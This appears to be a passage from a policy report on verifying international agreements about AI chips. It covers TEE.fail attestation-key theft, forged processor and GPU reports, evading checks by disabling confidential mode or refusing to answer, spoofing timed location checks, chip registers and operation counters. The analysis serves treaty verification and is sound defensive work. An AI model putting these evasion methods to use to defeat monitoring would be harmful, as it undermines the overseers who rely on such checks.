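The chip makers do not claim to protect against such an owner. According to *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025), AMD and Intel exclude sophisticated physical attacks and side channels (leaks through things like timing or power use) from their threat models. Nvidia excludes attackers who open the chip package. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) adds that the H100's security features were designed for clouds shared by many customers, and quotes a RAND report that they "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

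Researchers who build on these products usually adopt the same limits. PAL*M (2026), a system for proving facts about large AI models, treats the H100 as trusted hardware and excludes attacks on the memory connections and physical swaps of the GPU, both of which an inspected party could attempt.

A closer commercial comparison is the embedded device, such as a payment terminal, which an attacker may have on a workbench. A draft threat model for continuous attestation from MITRE (2026), an American non-profit research organisation, contrasts embedded devices with cloud systems, noting that adversaries of embedded devices often have physical access. An accelerator in an inspected data centre is housed like a cloud server but, like an embedded device, faces an adversary who may have physical access to it.

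The security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) disputes the makers' exclusion in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, arguing that physical access is exactly the threat that secure enclaves, another name for TEEs, are supposed to counter. The exclusion matters to a treaty drafter mostly because it affects which flaws get fixed. Intel, AMD and PCI-SIG prepared fixes for the IDE flaws, but a maker may decline to defend against an attack it considers out of scope.

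### TEE.fail

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed TEE.fail, a physical attack on the memory of current servers. The attacker needs access to the machine and control of its operating system, and an owner has both. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) reports that hobbyists could assemble the equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of a comparable set-up at around $170,000.

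The attack affects Intel's TDX and its older SGX, which protects individual programs instead of whole virtual machines. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6. The attack also affects AMD's SEV-SNP, including on the recent Zen 5 EPYC processors. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* explains that two related attacks from 2025, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on machines with the older DDR4 memory.

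Chuang and colleagues extracted attestation keys from Intel machines with "UpToDate" status, which is supposed to mean that no security fix is missing. With these keys, they could sign reports for software that was not running in a TEE. One forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still verified at Intel's highest trust level, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of Ritual, a blockchain company that uses TEEs. A verifier that compared those measurements with reference values would have rejected them, but an operator with the key could insert the hash of the permitted software instead.

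Forging a processor's report indirectly undermines the attestation of Nvidia's GPUs, because a remote party relies on both the processor's report and the GPU's. With a forged processor report, Chuang and colleagues could present a genuine Nvidia report from a different computer as their own. They ran two applications, including a front end for a language model, without TEE protection while still passing Nvidia's attestation.

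In the inspector's rack, a GPU's report would still show that a genuine chip with certain firmware had answered, but no longer that the chip was attached to the server under inspection or that the confidential virtual machine existed. A test calculation would also lose most of its value, because the operator could read and alter the inspector's program.

*TDX+C-GPU EAR profile* (Kostal, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, proposes a combined attestation result for an Intel virtual machine and its Nvidia GPUs, meant to prevent such substitutions. It would help against an operator who only borrows a GPU report. An operator who also has the processor's attestation key can still falsify the processor's half of the evidence, so the combined result would probably be worthless.

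Neither Intel nor AMD offered a fix. Intel repeated that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. Chuang and colleagues add that, according to Intel, updating a current processor's internal code cannot change how it encrypts memory. The weakness will therefore probably remain as long as these servers are in use.

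### Which keys researchers have extracted

*New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, a news report from the same week, describes TEE.fail as defeating the protections of all three chip makers, including Nvidia. This is too broad for Nvidia, because the researchers got around the GPU's attestation without breaking the GPU itself.

| Secret | Published result |
|---|---|
| Intel's attestation keys | Extracted; forged reports passed verification |
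| Keys of a program inside an AMD confidential virtual machine | Extracted |
| AMD's own attestation key | Not among the results that Chuang and colleagues report |
| Keys that a program keeps in a GPU's memory | Extracted from a workstation GPU |
| The key that Nvidia burns into a GPU's fuses | No known extraction |

The entry for GPU memory comes from *GPUBreach* (2026), in which an attacker who could already run programs on a GPU recovered a private key from another program on the same GPU in 44 of 1,000 attempts. The stolen keys belonged to ordinary encryption software, not to the GPU's attestation system. Still, the result shows that GPU memory is a poor place for secrets, including any keys an inspectorate might want to keep there.

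No published work by late 2026 appears to have extracted an Nvidia GPU's fused key, but this is weak evidence that the key is safe. Few outsiders have the equipment or documentation to try, and a government laboratory that succeeded would have strong reasons to keep it secret. An agreement should treat the fused key as not yet publicly broken, and include a plan for responding if a break becomes public.

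### What one stolen key permits

The damage from one stolen key depends on how carefully the verifier keeps records. An Intel attestation key belongs to one machine, but anyone who holds the key can sign false reports on any computer. If the verifier checks only that each report is valid, the operator could use one key to fake reports for any number of servers. Keeping a register of machines and accepting only one report from each limits the operator to one false server per stolen key.

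A register therefore forces the operator to repeat the theft, but repetition may be affordable. The Ritual employee puts the time for TEE.fail at about 15 minutes. If the 72 GPUs sit in nine servers and each server needs one extraction, the work takes 2 hours and 15 minutes. For 10,000 servers:

10,000 × 15 minutes = 2,500 hours

Ten technicians working 40 hours a week could finish in a little over six weeks. Opening and closing each server would add to that, but a state could still manage it.

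Ansari argues that physical attacks by states do not scale, because nobody could economically probe or edit thousands of chips one by one. This is plausible for attacks that require opening the chip itself, as reaching a GPU's fused key probably would. It is much less convincing for attacks like TEE.fail, which need only cheap equipment and leave the processor working. Ansari considers a back door inserted during design or manufacture the more serious threat from a state, since it would affect an entire production run.

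If an operator extracted a GPU's fused key, software could answer attestation requests in that GPU's place while the real chip did undeclared work elsewhere. Each theft would compromise only one chip's identity, whereas a key stolen from the maker's certificate system could compromise many.

### Why revocation comes too late

Revocation works well when the victim of a key theft wants to report it. Here the machine's owner is the one extracting the key and has no reason to report it. The extraction doesn't change the machine's status with the manufacturer either, so the certificate stays valid until someone discovers the forgery by other means.

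Once a stolen key is discovered, the remedy differs between processors and GPUs. On Intel's processors, the owner can reset the machine's attestation identity. According to the Ritual employee, this invalidates statements that others have signed about the old identity, so forgeries that rely on that identity should fail. But the owner still has the vulnerable memory and could steal the new key the same day. A reset is useful only if inspectors watch it, record the new identity and seal the server before they leave.

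A GPU's fused key is permanent, so a reset can't replace it. If the maker revokes the chip's certificate, the parties would have to decide whether the owner must destroy the chip, place it under seal or accept some other form of monitoring.

### Switching the feature off and refusing to answer

An owner may be able to avoid attestation without attacking anything, by turning off confidential mode. Cocoon's *GPU Confidential Computing*, a set-up guide for GPU servers, gives the host's administrator one command that turns the mode on and another that returns the GPU to normal use. A customer would notice the change and stop sending data, but the owner's own programs don't need confidential mode.

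The owner can also ignore the inspector's request. Cryptography can't compel a reply, so the agreement has to set a consequence for not replying. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests presuming that a party that refuses to cooperate has committed a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation. The agreement could also make refusal itself a violation, so that nobody has to prove what the chip was doing.

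Such a rule needs some tolerance, because chips also stop answering when they break. Suppose the parties allow 1% of declared chips to be out of service. In a data centre with 10,000 accelerators, the operator could then keep any 100 of them from answering at any time. A fixed repair deadline would limit this, especially if inspectors could examine any unresponsive chip in person and keep the broken ones under seal. To use the full allowance, the operator would then need 100 chips that really don't work.

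Switching off attestation before a sale or transfer raises a similar problem. The agreement would need to keep a chip on the register until inspectors had seen it destroyed or handed over. Otherwise, an owner could hide a chip by falsely declaring it scrapped.

### Evidence of tampering instead of immunity to it

No commercial accelerator is known to resist a state with unlimited access to it, but Ansari thinks an agreement can go ahead without one. He compares AI verification with the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which relies on seals, records and visits. A state that attacks its own chips might succeed, but the attack should leave evidence that inspectors can find later. For companies and criminal groups, his standard is only that cheating must cost more than compliance.

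The table lists the main proposals. Most of its readiness judgements come from Ansari and from Baker and colleagues. Chuang and colleagues are the source for memory encryption.

| Safeguard | Readiness or cost | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspections | Usable now | Need many staff and leave gaps between visits |
| Sealed server enclosures | Suitable enclosures still have to be designed and made | Repairs, and tampering before the server is sealed |
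| Random sampling of chips | Checking a scanned chip against its design is an open research problem | Can miss a small number of altered chips |
| Stronger memory encryption | Needs more research and new processors | Does nothing for installed servers |
| Companion processor in a protected enclosure | High physical security could take several years | Both sides must trust the companion |
| Network taps and power sensors | Some versions could be fitted to existing chips; technical problems remain | Need trusted computers to analyse the data |

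Enclosures address TEE.fail most directly, because they keep the owner away from the memory. An ordinary seal shows that someone has opened the server. A more ambitious enclosure would also erase the secrets inside if it detected an intrusion. Both conflict with maintenance, since large data centres regularly replace failed parts. Whenever technicians opened a server, the inspectorate would have to treat its processor keys as suspect until an inspector had supervised a reset.

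Sealing also doesn't help if the owner has already copied the key. Many accelerators have been in their owners' hands for years, and nobody can show that their keys were never copied. Inspectors could take custody of new chips at the factory or on delivery, but for old ones they would have to rely on the difficulty of extracting a fused key.

Random sampling works best against tampering on a large scale. If a share *p* of the chips has been altered, and inspectors examine *n* chips with a test that always recognises an altered one, then for a large data centre:

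chance of finding at least one ≈ 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 1% of the chips are altered, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip. If 0.1% are altered, the chance falls to 26%. In a rack of 72 chips with one altered, inspectors who examined five would find it about 7% of the time. Sampling GPUs also would not reveal the theft of a processor's key from its memory, so the sample would have to include whole servers. Even a whole server may show no trace of the attack once the attacker's equipment has been removed.

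Stronger memory encryption would protect the processor's key. Earlier Intel processors for PCs had it, including protection against altered and replayed data, but only for a small amount of memory. Chuang and colleagues say that Intel gave up these guarantees to raise the limit from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. They call for research into encryption that is strong and also covers large amounts of memory. For now, they suggest accepting only particular processors known to be in physically secure places. Under a treaty, inspectors would have to secure those places, since they could not rely on the assurances they are trying to check.

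Others are already trying to add such assurances to attestation. Intel has published a format called Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which a company signs a statement that it controls a processor. The owner's signature doesn't help when the owner is the suspect, but an inspectorate might sign a similar statement after sealing a server. Intel's software had not shipped when the Ritual employee wrote about it, and AMD had announced no equivalent. A separate project, Proof of Cloud, has people visit data centres to confirm where individual processors are. Like treaty inspections, this doesn't scale, because someone has to visit every processor.

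Companion hardware would shift some of the trust away from the accelerator. In the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee (FlexHEG) proposal, a second processor in a protected enclosure monitors the data entering and leaving the AI chip. Its designers recommend open-source security circuits, such as Caliptra, so that both governments can examine the design. Ansari notes that nobody has published how much FlexHEG would slow the chip. He also cites an estimate that on-chip metering, a related idea, would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely.

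Baker and colleagues prefer to combine several such methods, so that an operator would have to defeat them all at once. They expect that operators could still circumvent the technical ones until research advances. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need less preparation and could complement the seals. Stealing keys from thousands of servers would involve technicians, supervisors and guards, any of whom might talk. How much an inspectorate could rely on this would depend on how many people took part and how loyal or frightened they were.

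## Claims about chips: identity, number and location

An agreement that limits AI chips would probably require each party to prove three claims: that each chip is the one it declared, that it has declared all its chips, and that they are where it said they were. SPDM supports the claim about identity well and the claim about location only roughly, and it has no message for showing that a party has declared all its chips.

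| Treaty claim | SPDM message that helps | What is missing | Evidence from outside the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| This is the declared chip | GET_CERTIFICATE and CHALLENGE | A link between the key and the physical chip | Supervised enrolment, seals |
| These are all the chips | None | Any sign of chips that nobody queries | Production and sales records, searches for hidden sites, informants |
| They are where the party declared them | CHALLENGE, if someone times the answer | A steady, known signing time | Trusted computers at known places, inspections |

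### A register of declared chips

A device certificate works like a serial number that nobody can copy onto another chip, as long as the private key stays secret. To start a register, the inspectorate checks each chip with GET_CERTIFICATE and CHALLENGE, then records a hash of its permanent public key, along with the chip's model and declared site. At the next inspection, the inspectorate challenges the chip again and looks up the key's hash in the register.

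*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include a register of chip locations, and six would also track production. The paper cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. At one kilobyte per entry, a register of all of them would take about 20 gigabytes, which fits on a phone.

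The register prevents an operator from showing the same chips twice. Suppose a state has declared 10,000 chips at each of two sites but has secretly moved the second site's chips elsewhere. Between visits, it could truck the first site's chips to the second, and an inspector who only counted chips would find both sites full. With a register, the inspector would see that the keys found at the second site belong at the first.

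On some equipment, an inspector could collect the evidence without installing software on the servers. In Nvidia's switch trays, the units that hold a rack's switches, a management controller accepts ordinary web requests. One request returns the certificate chain in SPDM slot 0, and another takes a nonce and returns signed measurements. Nvidia describes these requests for the trays' security chips, so the inspector would have to find out whether the GPUs support them too.

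A full register would show a rival where a state keeps its computing power, which the state may regard as a military secret. To limit this disclosure, the parties could exchange only a hash of each entry, computed with a secret random number so that nobody can guess the contents. When inspectors chose a site to visit, the state would reveal the entries for that site, and the inspectors would check them against the hashes.

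The treaty claim is about chips, but the register identifies only keys, so an operator who has extracted a chip's key can use it to respond to attestation challenges while the chip is somewhere else. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel) proposes recognising a GPU by a fingerprint of its hardware instead of a stored key. The method re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests, and distinguishing a few GPUs is much easier than distinguishing millions. For now, inspectors would have to enrol chips under supervision and seal the servers afterwards.

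### Why attestation cannot reveal undeclared chips

If 10,000 chips each sign a response with their own registered key, and nobody has stolen a key, the state has at least 10,000 chips. But the treaty claim is that it has no more than 10,000, and no number of valid signatures can show that. An undeclared chip never receives a request, and its owner can keep it off every network the inspectorate can reach.

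An upper limit has to come from production records:

most chips the state can have = chips ever made − chips destroyed − chips confirmed in other hands

With today's records, this limit would be very loose. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Most of the 4.5 million may be in legitimate use, but they would fill more than 60,000 racks of 72 chips each. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is, and Epoch has identified the facilities that house only about 3 million chips, or 15% of the total.

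Smuggling makes the sales records less reliable. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the United States arrested a man accused of sending China more than $300 million worth of GPU servers, with paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore. An inspectorate that relied on such paperwork would subtract those chips from the maximum number China could have. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* cites an Epoch estimate that smuggled GPUs supply around a third of China's AI computing power, and possibly most of it.

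Future chips would be easier to count. If each chip's key were entered in the register before the chip left the factory, inspectors would have a complete list of keys, and a diverted chip's key would be unaccounted for. Koopmanschap and Barten consider production tracking feasible because so few companies are involved. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Any factories in China that make AI chips would also have to admit inspectors. The makers of existing chips presumably have records of the certificates they issued, but would have to share them.

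Even perfect tracking of new chips would leave inspectors to find the existing ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that search to fail first as violations require less computing power. Satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A hidden rack of 72 chips would hold less than 1% of that number. Inspectors could also use power records, informants and whistleblowers, but a small site employs fewer people and leaves fewer traces.

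Published AI models can also contain evidence of the type of GPU used to make them. Fakti's *AI's "DNA" reveals China's secrets* describes a method by the American researcher Will Depue for finding it. Before training, a developer fills a model with pseudorandom numbers. Their arrangement depends on the type of GPU that generates them, and traces of it can survive training. Depue found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs in six models from four Chinese companies. His method also gave the right answer for 24 models whose developers had already named their hardware.

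This could reveal that a state's developers had used a kind of chip it had not declared. But the traces don't show how many chips were used or where, and Chinese companies also rent Nvidia chips in other countries. The method also requires access to the model's weights, and a developer who knew about it could generate the starting numbers on a different chip.

Attestation can help trace an undeclared chip once inspectors have found it. If the chip responds to an attestation request, its certificate identifies the exact unit, and the maker's sales records may show which buyer it came from.

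### How a timed answer limits distance

An ordinary accelerator can't measure its own location, but the time it takes to answer a request limits how far away it can be. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a trusted "landmark" server at a known place that sends the chip a request and times the round trip. The chip's reply proves its identity, and because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply means the chip can't be far away. The landmark uses its own clock, so the chip doesn't need an accurate one.

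Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. A round trip covers the distance twice, so each millisecond allows about 100 km:

greatest distance in km = 100 × (total time − shortest possible signing time)

Both times are in milliseconds. Real cables take detours and network equipment adds delays, so the chip is usually much closer than the limit. With several landmarks, the chip must lie within the limit for each, which narrows the area where it could be.

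*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) points out that attackers can add delay but cannot remove it, so they can only make a chip seem further away. GPS is more precise, but it is easy to fake and its signals don't get through data-centre walls.

A state might exploit two exceptions to Dorsey's rule. First, radio signals travel through air at almost 300 km per millisecond, so a state that built a direct radio link could place a chip up to 50% further away than the fibre formula allows. A strict inspectorate would therefore use 150 km per millisecond of round-trip time. Second, an operator who could guess the nonce could obtain the signed answer in advance and send it from a computer next to the landmark.

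Variation in signing time loosens the limit. For example, a signal takes 0.5 milliseconds to travel from the landmark to a chip 50 km away and back, and the chip might need at least 3 milliseconds to sign.

| Actual signing time (ms) | Total time (ms) | Limit after subtracting 3 ms | Limit with nothing subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 3.5 | 50 km | 350 km |
| 3.5 | 4.0 | 100 km | 400 km |
| 5.0 | 5.5 | 250 km | 550 km |
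| 13.0 | 13.5 | 1,050 km | 1,350 km |

Each extra millisecond of signing time adds 100 km to the upper limit on the chip's distance from the landmark. The landmark can repeat the challenge many times and use only the fastest answer, since a single fast answer rules out greater distances.

Subtracting the signing time is safe only if the chip can't sign any faster. If the operator cut the signing time from 3 milliseconds to 1, a chip 250 km away could answer in 3.5 milliseconds, and the inspector would calculate a limit of 50 km. A cautious inspectorate would subtract nothing and accept the looser limit in the last column.

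### Whether an SPDM challenge is fast and steady enough

In the 2023 software benchmark, the emulated device took about 3.5 milliseconds to answer a challenge, but DMTF's rules allow up to one second. A one-second response would limit the distance only to about 100,000 km, which excludes nowhere on Earth because no two places are more than about 20,000 km apart. The inspectorate would itself therefore have to measure how long each chip model takes to respond.

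The landmark only needs to time the CHALLENGE and its answer, because the two sides can exchange the earlier messages beforehand. However, the operator's server has to pass the nonce to the chip and collect the answer, which adds a delay that may vary with the server's workload.

An ordinary challenge could still be enough to show which country a chip is in. Suppose an exporter declares a chip in southern Malaysia, and the landmark is in nearby Singapore. If signing takes 3.5 milliseconds and the network adds 5, the chip can be at most 850 km from the landmark, even if neither delay is subtracted from the response time. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so the signal's round trip to a chip there would alone take about 20 milliseconds.

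A treaty inspector usually needs to know which building a chip is in. If a second hall is 1 km away, the round trip to it takes only 10 microseconds longer, so a variation of 1 millisecond in signing time would hide the difference. Moving the landmark into the declared building doesn't solve this, because the chip's signing time would still vary. Timing could show that the 72 chips answering for the inspector's rack are not on another continent, but not that they are in the rack.

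SPDM's encrypted sessions might allow a tighter limit without a new protocol. Once the inspectorate's computer has opened a session with a chip, it can send a heartbeat message, which the chip answers using the session keys instead of a signature. The operator can't obtain the answer early, because only the inspectorate's computer can create a valid request. Session-key cryptography is usually much faster than signing, so the chip's response time might vary less. But DMTF did not design heartbeats to measure distance, and someone would have to test whether response times on real accelerators vary by no more than a few microseconds.

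Without such a test, inspectors have to confirm in person which building the chips are in, for example by following the cables from each server. Between visits, they could rely on seals and cameras. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include on-site inspectors and five include tamper-proof cameras.

### The H100 demonstrations and CSET's assessment

Researchers have demonstrated timed location checks on Nvidia's H100. According to Transformer, the landmarks were servers from Google Cloud Run, a commercial service, so a working system might not need its own servers. Dorsey, who supports the method, writes that it can identify which country a chip is in without hardware changes. The demonstrations make the idea credible, but neither account gives a measured error in kilometres or specifies whether the H100 responded over SPDM.

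In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, expects a software-only system to cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer cites another IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. A million dollars would pay for only 40 such servers for one year, so the lower estimate presumably leaves out most of the landmarks or assumes cheaper ones. Even the highest figure is only about 60 cents a year for each of the world's 20.2 million chips.

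In *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen judge location methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. They prefer timed checks, which they call ping-based, to inventory software, inspections by video or mail, and other kinds of geolocation. They also find timed checks more cost-effective than physical inspections and easier to extend as the number of chips grows.

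CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". It recommends one central system of timed checks, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. It expects the system to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but warns that the method's significant shortcomings have received too little attention. A treaty body could likewise use leads to decide which sites to visit, but it would need stronger evidence before accusing a state of moving chips.

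CSET also wants a certified third party to run the landmarks, to avoid conflicts of interest. Those conflicts would be more serious under a treaty, because a government that controlled the landmarks could invent or hide violations. Each side could run its own landmarks and compare results, but the inspected state would have to let the other side place some of them near its data centres.

### The Chip Security Act

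The Chip Security Act would make location checks a legal requirement for advanced American AI chips sent abroad. Members of both parties introduced it in Congress in May 2025. A draft from that July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), lets companies choose among several mechanisms:

- regular on-site audits or inventories;
- regular certifications by an American company that keeps secure control of the chips;
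- timed checks from a trusted landmark server;
- any other method that the Secretary of Commerce finds can verify location with "significant confidence".

Only the timed checks would require a response from the chip. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the bill, points out that audits would suit data centres with no outside network connection. A treaty would need the same option for military sites.

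The draft gives the Commerce Department a year after the law passes to introduce the requirement. Exporters would have to report credible signs that a chip had moved, changed hands or been tampered with. The department could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, which would amount to a national chip register. The draft doesn't direct the department to require kill switches or location hardware built into the chip.

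In July 2025, chip and technology industry groups, including the Semiconductor Industry Association, called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a review of their technical feasibility first. In March 2026, the association called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia is a member, but Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia staff told him privately that the company could do what the bill required. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) also reports that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

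The industry's commercial objection is harder to dismiss. Foreign customers may not want chips that report to the American government, and some might turn to Huawei instead. An agreement that applied the same checks to every chipmaker would reduce this problem.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026, according to El Español. It had not become law when Nvidia announced its own location requirement on 30 November. Several lawmakers wanted to attach the bill and other chip proposals to the annual defence bill, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

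### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia will require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States to verify the identity and location of their chips with Fleet Intelligence, a free Nvidia tool. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the records are used in audits by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. This is probably the first time a government has used GPU attestation to enforce export controls.

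The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, or about 0.5% of Epoch's worldwide count of AI chips from all makers. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery, according to Martin (2026), *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. The company has not disclosed any penalties for customers who fail to comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

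Nvidia announced the tool in December 2025 as an optional service for monitoring things like temperature, power use and faults. To check the GPUs' identity and firmware, a program on each server also sends their signed measurements to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service. Nvidia says these checks run daily or on demand.

Nvidia does not mention SPDM in its description of these checks. Nvidia's *RPM Installation*, a guide to setting up the program, lists a command-line tool called nvattest as a required component. According to Nvidia's *Introduction* to nvattest, the tool obtains GPU evidence through NVML, Nvidia's management library. The evidence probably originates as an SPDM measurement response that the driver passes on, since the driver already uses SPDM to communicate with Hopper GPUs in confidential mode. An inspectorate would need Nvidia to confirm this and supply the full signed message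 log so that inspectors could check the evidence themselves.

The proof of location is less clear. Fleet Intelligence groups servers into "compute zones", which Nvidia describes as machines enrolled in the same physical or cloud location. If the operator assigns a zone, it shows only where the operator says the machines are. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system infers location from server data and communication delays, but Nvidia's technical descriptions of the tool don't explain such a method. Customers can download the inventory as a CSV file, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*. Anyone can edit a CSV file, so an auditor should get the records directly from the service.

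Fleet Intelligence can attest only Blackwell and newer GPUs. It can monitor an H100 or H200 but can't obtain signed proof of the chip's identity, although both models can produce a signed report in confidential mode. An agreement that covered older chips would need different software to attest them.

According to the installation guide, the tool's attestation works on Blackwell systems that are not in confidential mode. A Blackwell GPU can therefore sign evidence of its identity and firmware during ordinary work, and its operator would not have to reset it for each treaty inspection or accept the slower speed of confidential mode.

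## Claims about use: configuration, computation and workload

A register and timed challenges can show which chips a state has declared and roughly where they are, but not what those chips are doing. An agreement may also limit a chip's settings, how much computation it does or what kind of work it runs. SPDM can truthfully report any of these only if some component measures it. Current accelerators measure some of their settings. At least one has counters for operations, but an inspector could not rely on them, and no current accelerator is known to identify its workload.

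A limited search of research preprints in late 2026 found no work that specifies how SPDM or TDISP would carry such claims under a treaty. The closest match, *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), mentions SPDM as a way to protect the channel between a confidential virtual machine and a GPU, but is about the identity of AI agents. The sample encoding and the assessments of each claim below are therefore based on this report's own reading of the specifications, and no standards body has reviewed them.

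### Permitted settings

An agreement might require every declared chip to run in a certain mode, for example with debugging off. The chip's start-up code or security processor can read such a setting and sign it. An H100's signed report already shows whether the chip is in developer mode, and Nvidia's ConnectX-8 network adapter reports hashes of its firmware configuration.

A hash is enough if the agreement permits only a few configurations, because the verifier can list their hashes in advance. If a chip returns any other hash, the verifier learns that the configuration differs but not how. A requester can ask for the raw value, but DMTF allows a device to return only the hash if the raw data is confidential. An agreement would therefore have to name the settings that chips must report as raw values.

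As with firmware, the operator could change a setting between visits. SPDM has an optional function that could expose this, called the measurement extension log. The device adds an entry to the log at events its maker chooses, such as loading firmware or changing a setting, and includes the entry in a running hash. An inspector would check the log in four steps:

1. Request the running hash with a signature.
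2. Request the log, which has no signature of its own.
3. Repeat the hash calculation over the entries.
4. Compare the result with the signed hash.

If the two match, nobody has removed, changed or reordered an entry. If the chip added an entry between the requests, the two will differ, and the inspector has to request the hash again.

DMTF lets a device keep the log through restarts and record each restart as an entry. An inspector who came once a month could then see that a chip had entered a forbidden mode between visits. But a maker may also clear the log at every restart, and no accelerator is known to keep a permanent one. A permanent log would need storage that the operator can't erase, and the code that writes the entries would have to run before any firmware the operator can choose.

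### Limits on the links between chips

Groups of chips training a large model must exchange gradients, the corrections they calculate for the model's parameters, while groups answering questions with a finished model need to send out only text. Scher and Thiergart (2024) therefore suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to each other but a very slow link to everything else.

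A rough calculation shows how large the difference is. Suppose each of the 128 chips produces 10,000 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, at four bytes each:

128 × 10,000 × 4 bytes = 5.12 megabytes per second

A model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes per gradient, produces 200 gigabytes of gradients for each exchange. Sending them over a link just fast enough to carry the text would take almost 11 hours.

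However, developers are learning to train with less communication. Ansari cites INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet on computers that synchronised only once every 38 minutes. He also cites a claim that large-scale training can now be done with a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. If a developer could cut the exchange from 200 gigabytes to 2, it would take about six and a half minutes over the slow link.

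A looser limit would have little effect. One proposal, which began with a request for comment from the US Bureau of Industry and Security, would hold chips to less than 1 gigabyte per second outside an approved group. At 1 gigabyte per second, transferring even the full 200 gigabytes would take just over three minutes. Ansari found no quantitative analysis of which limit would prevent the largest training runs and still permit legitimate scientific computing. The parties would need a way to lower the limit as training methods improve.

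Proving compliance would require the component that controls each link to enforce the limit and report it. Ansari notes that no chip has such a built-in limit today and rates the idea as speculative. Reporting the limit would be easier than enforcing it. Nvidia's sixth-generation NVLink chip already supports SPDM, so the company could presumably add a link setting to the chip's measurements, although NVLink is outside TDISP.

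Even if every GPU reported accurately, the operator could still add an undeclared network card to the server. Scher and Thiergart instead rely on inspectors with physical access, an approach they think needs only minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors could fit a slow network device at the only network connection out of each group of chips, check the cables and seal the enclosure. SPDM could then confirm that device's identity and firmware. Ansari is also more optimistic about limits outside the chip, which he expects in the near term.

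### Counting operations

Laws already use operation counts as thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Ansari points out that the EU, the United States and the UK all rely on figures that developers report themselves, and have no independent technical way to check them.

A chip that averages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second performs about 10²¹ in 30 days, and the inspector's rack of 72 such chips performs about 7.5 × 10²². Reaching 10²⁵ in a month would take 134 such racks, or more than 9,600 chips, and the inspector would have to add up the counts from all of them. If the total for all declared chips stayed below the threshold, no training run on those chips alone could have exceeded it. If the total was higher, the inspector could not tell from the counts whether the chips had worked on one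 large model or thousands of small jobs.

According to Ansari, who cites a RAND report, the H100 already has counters for operations, instructions, memory accesses, power use and traffic over NVLink and PCIe. Nvidia built them for debugging, and software can reach them through the firmware, so a determined operator might be able to stop or reset them. Full confidential mode, which best protects the rest of the evidence, also switches off the performance counters, so an inspector could not use them in that mode.

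Adapting these counters would be the cheapest approach, but Ansari considers it the weakest against a hostile operator. He compares it with two designs that need new hardware:

- In a design by Petrie, thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip each hold an allowance that shrinks with every authorised computation. The chip stops working when the allowance runs out. At 40,000 transistors per block, 10,000 blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. The blocks would be exposed across the whole chip, with no single protective barrier around them.
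- In FlexHEG, the proposal for a companion processor in a protected enclosure, that processor would also count the AI chip's operations, without counting any twice. A single successful break-in would defeat it.

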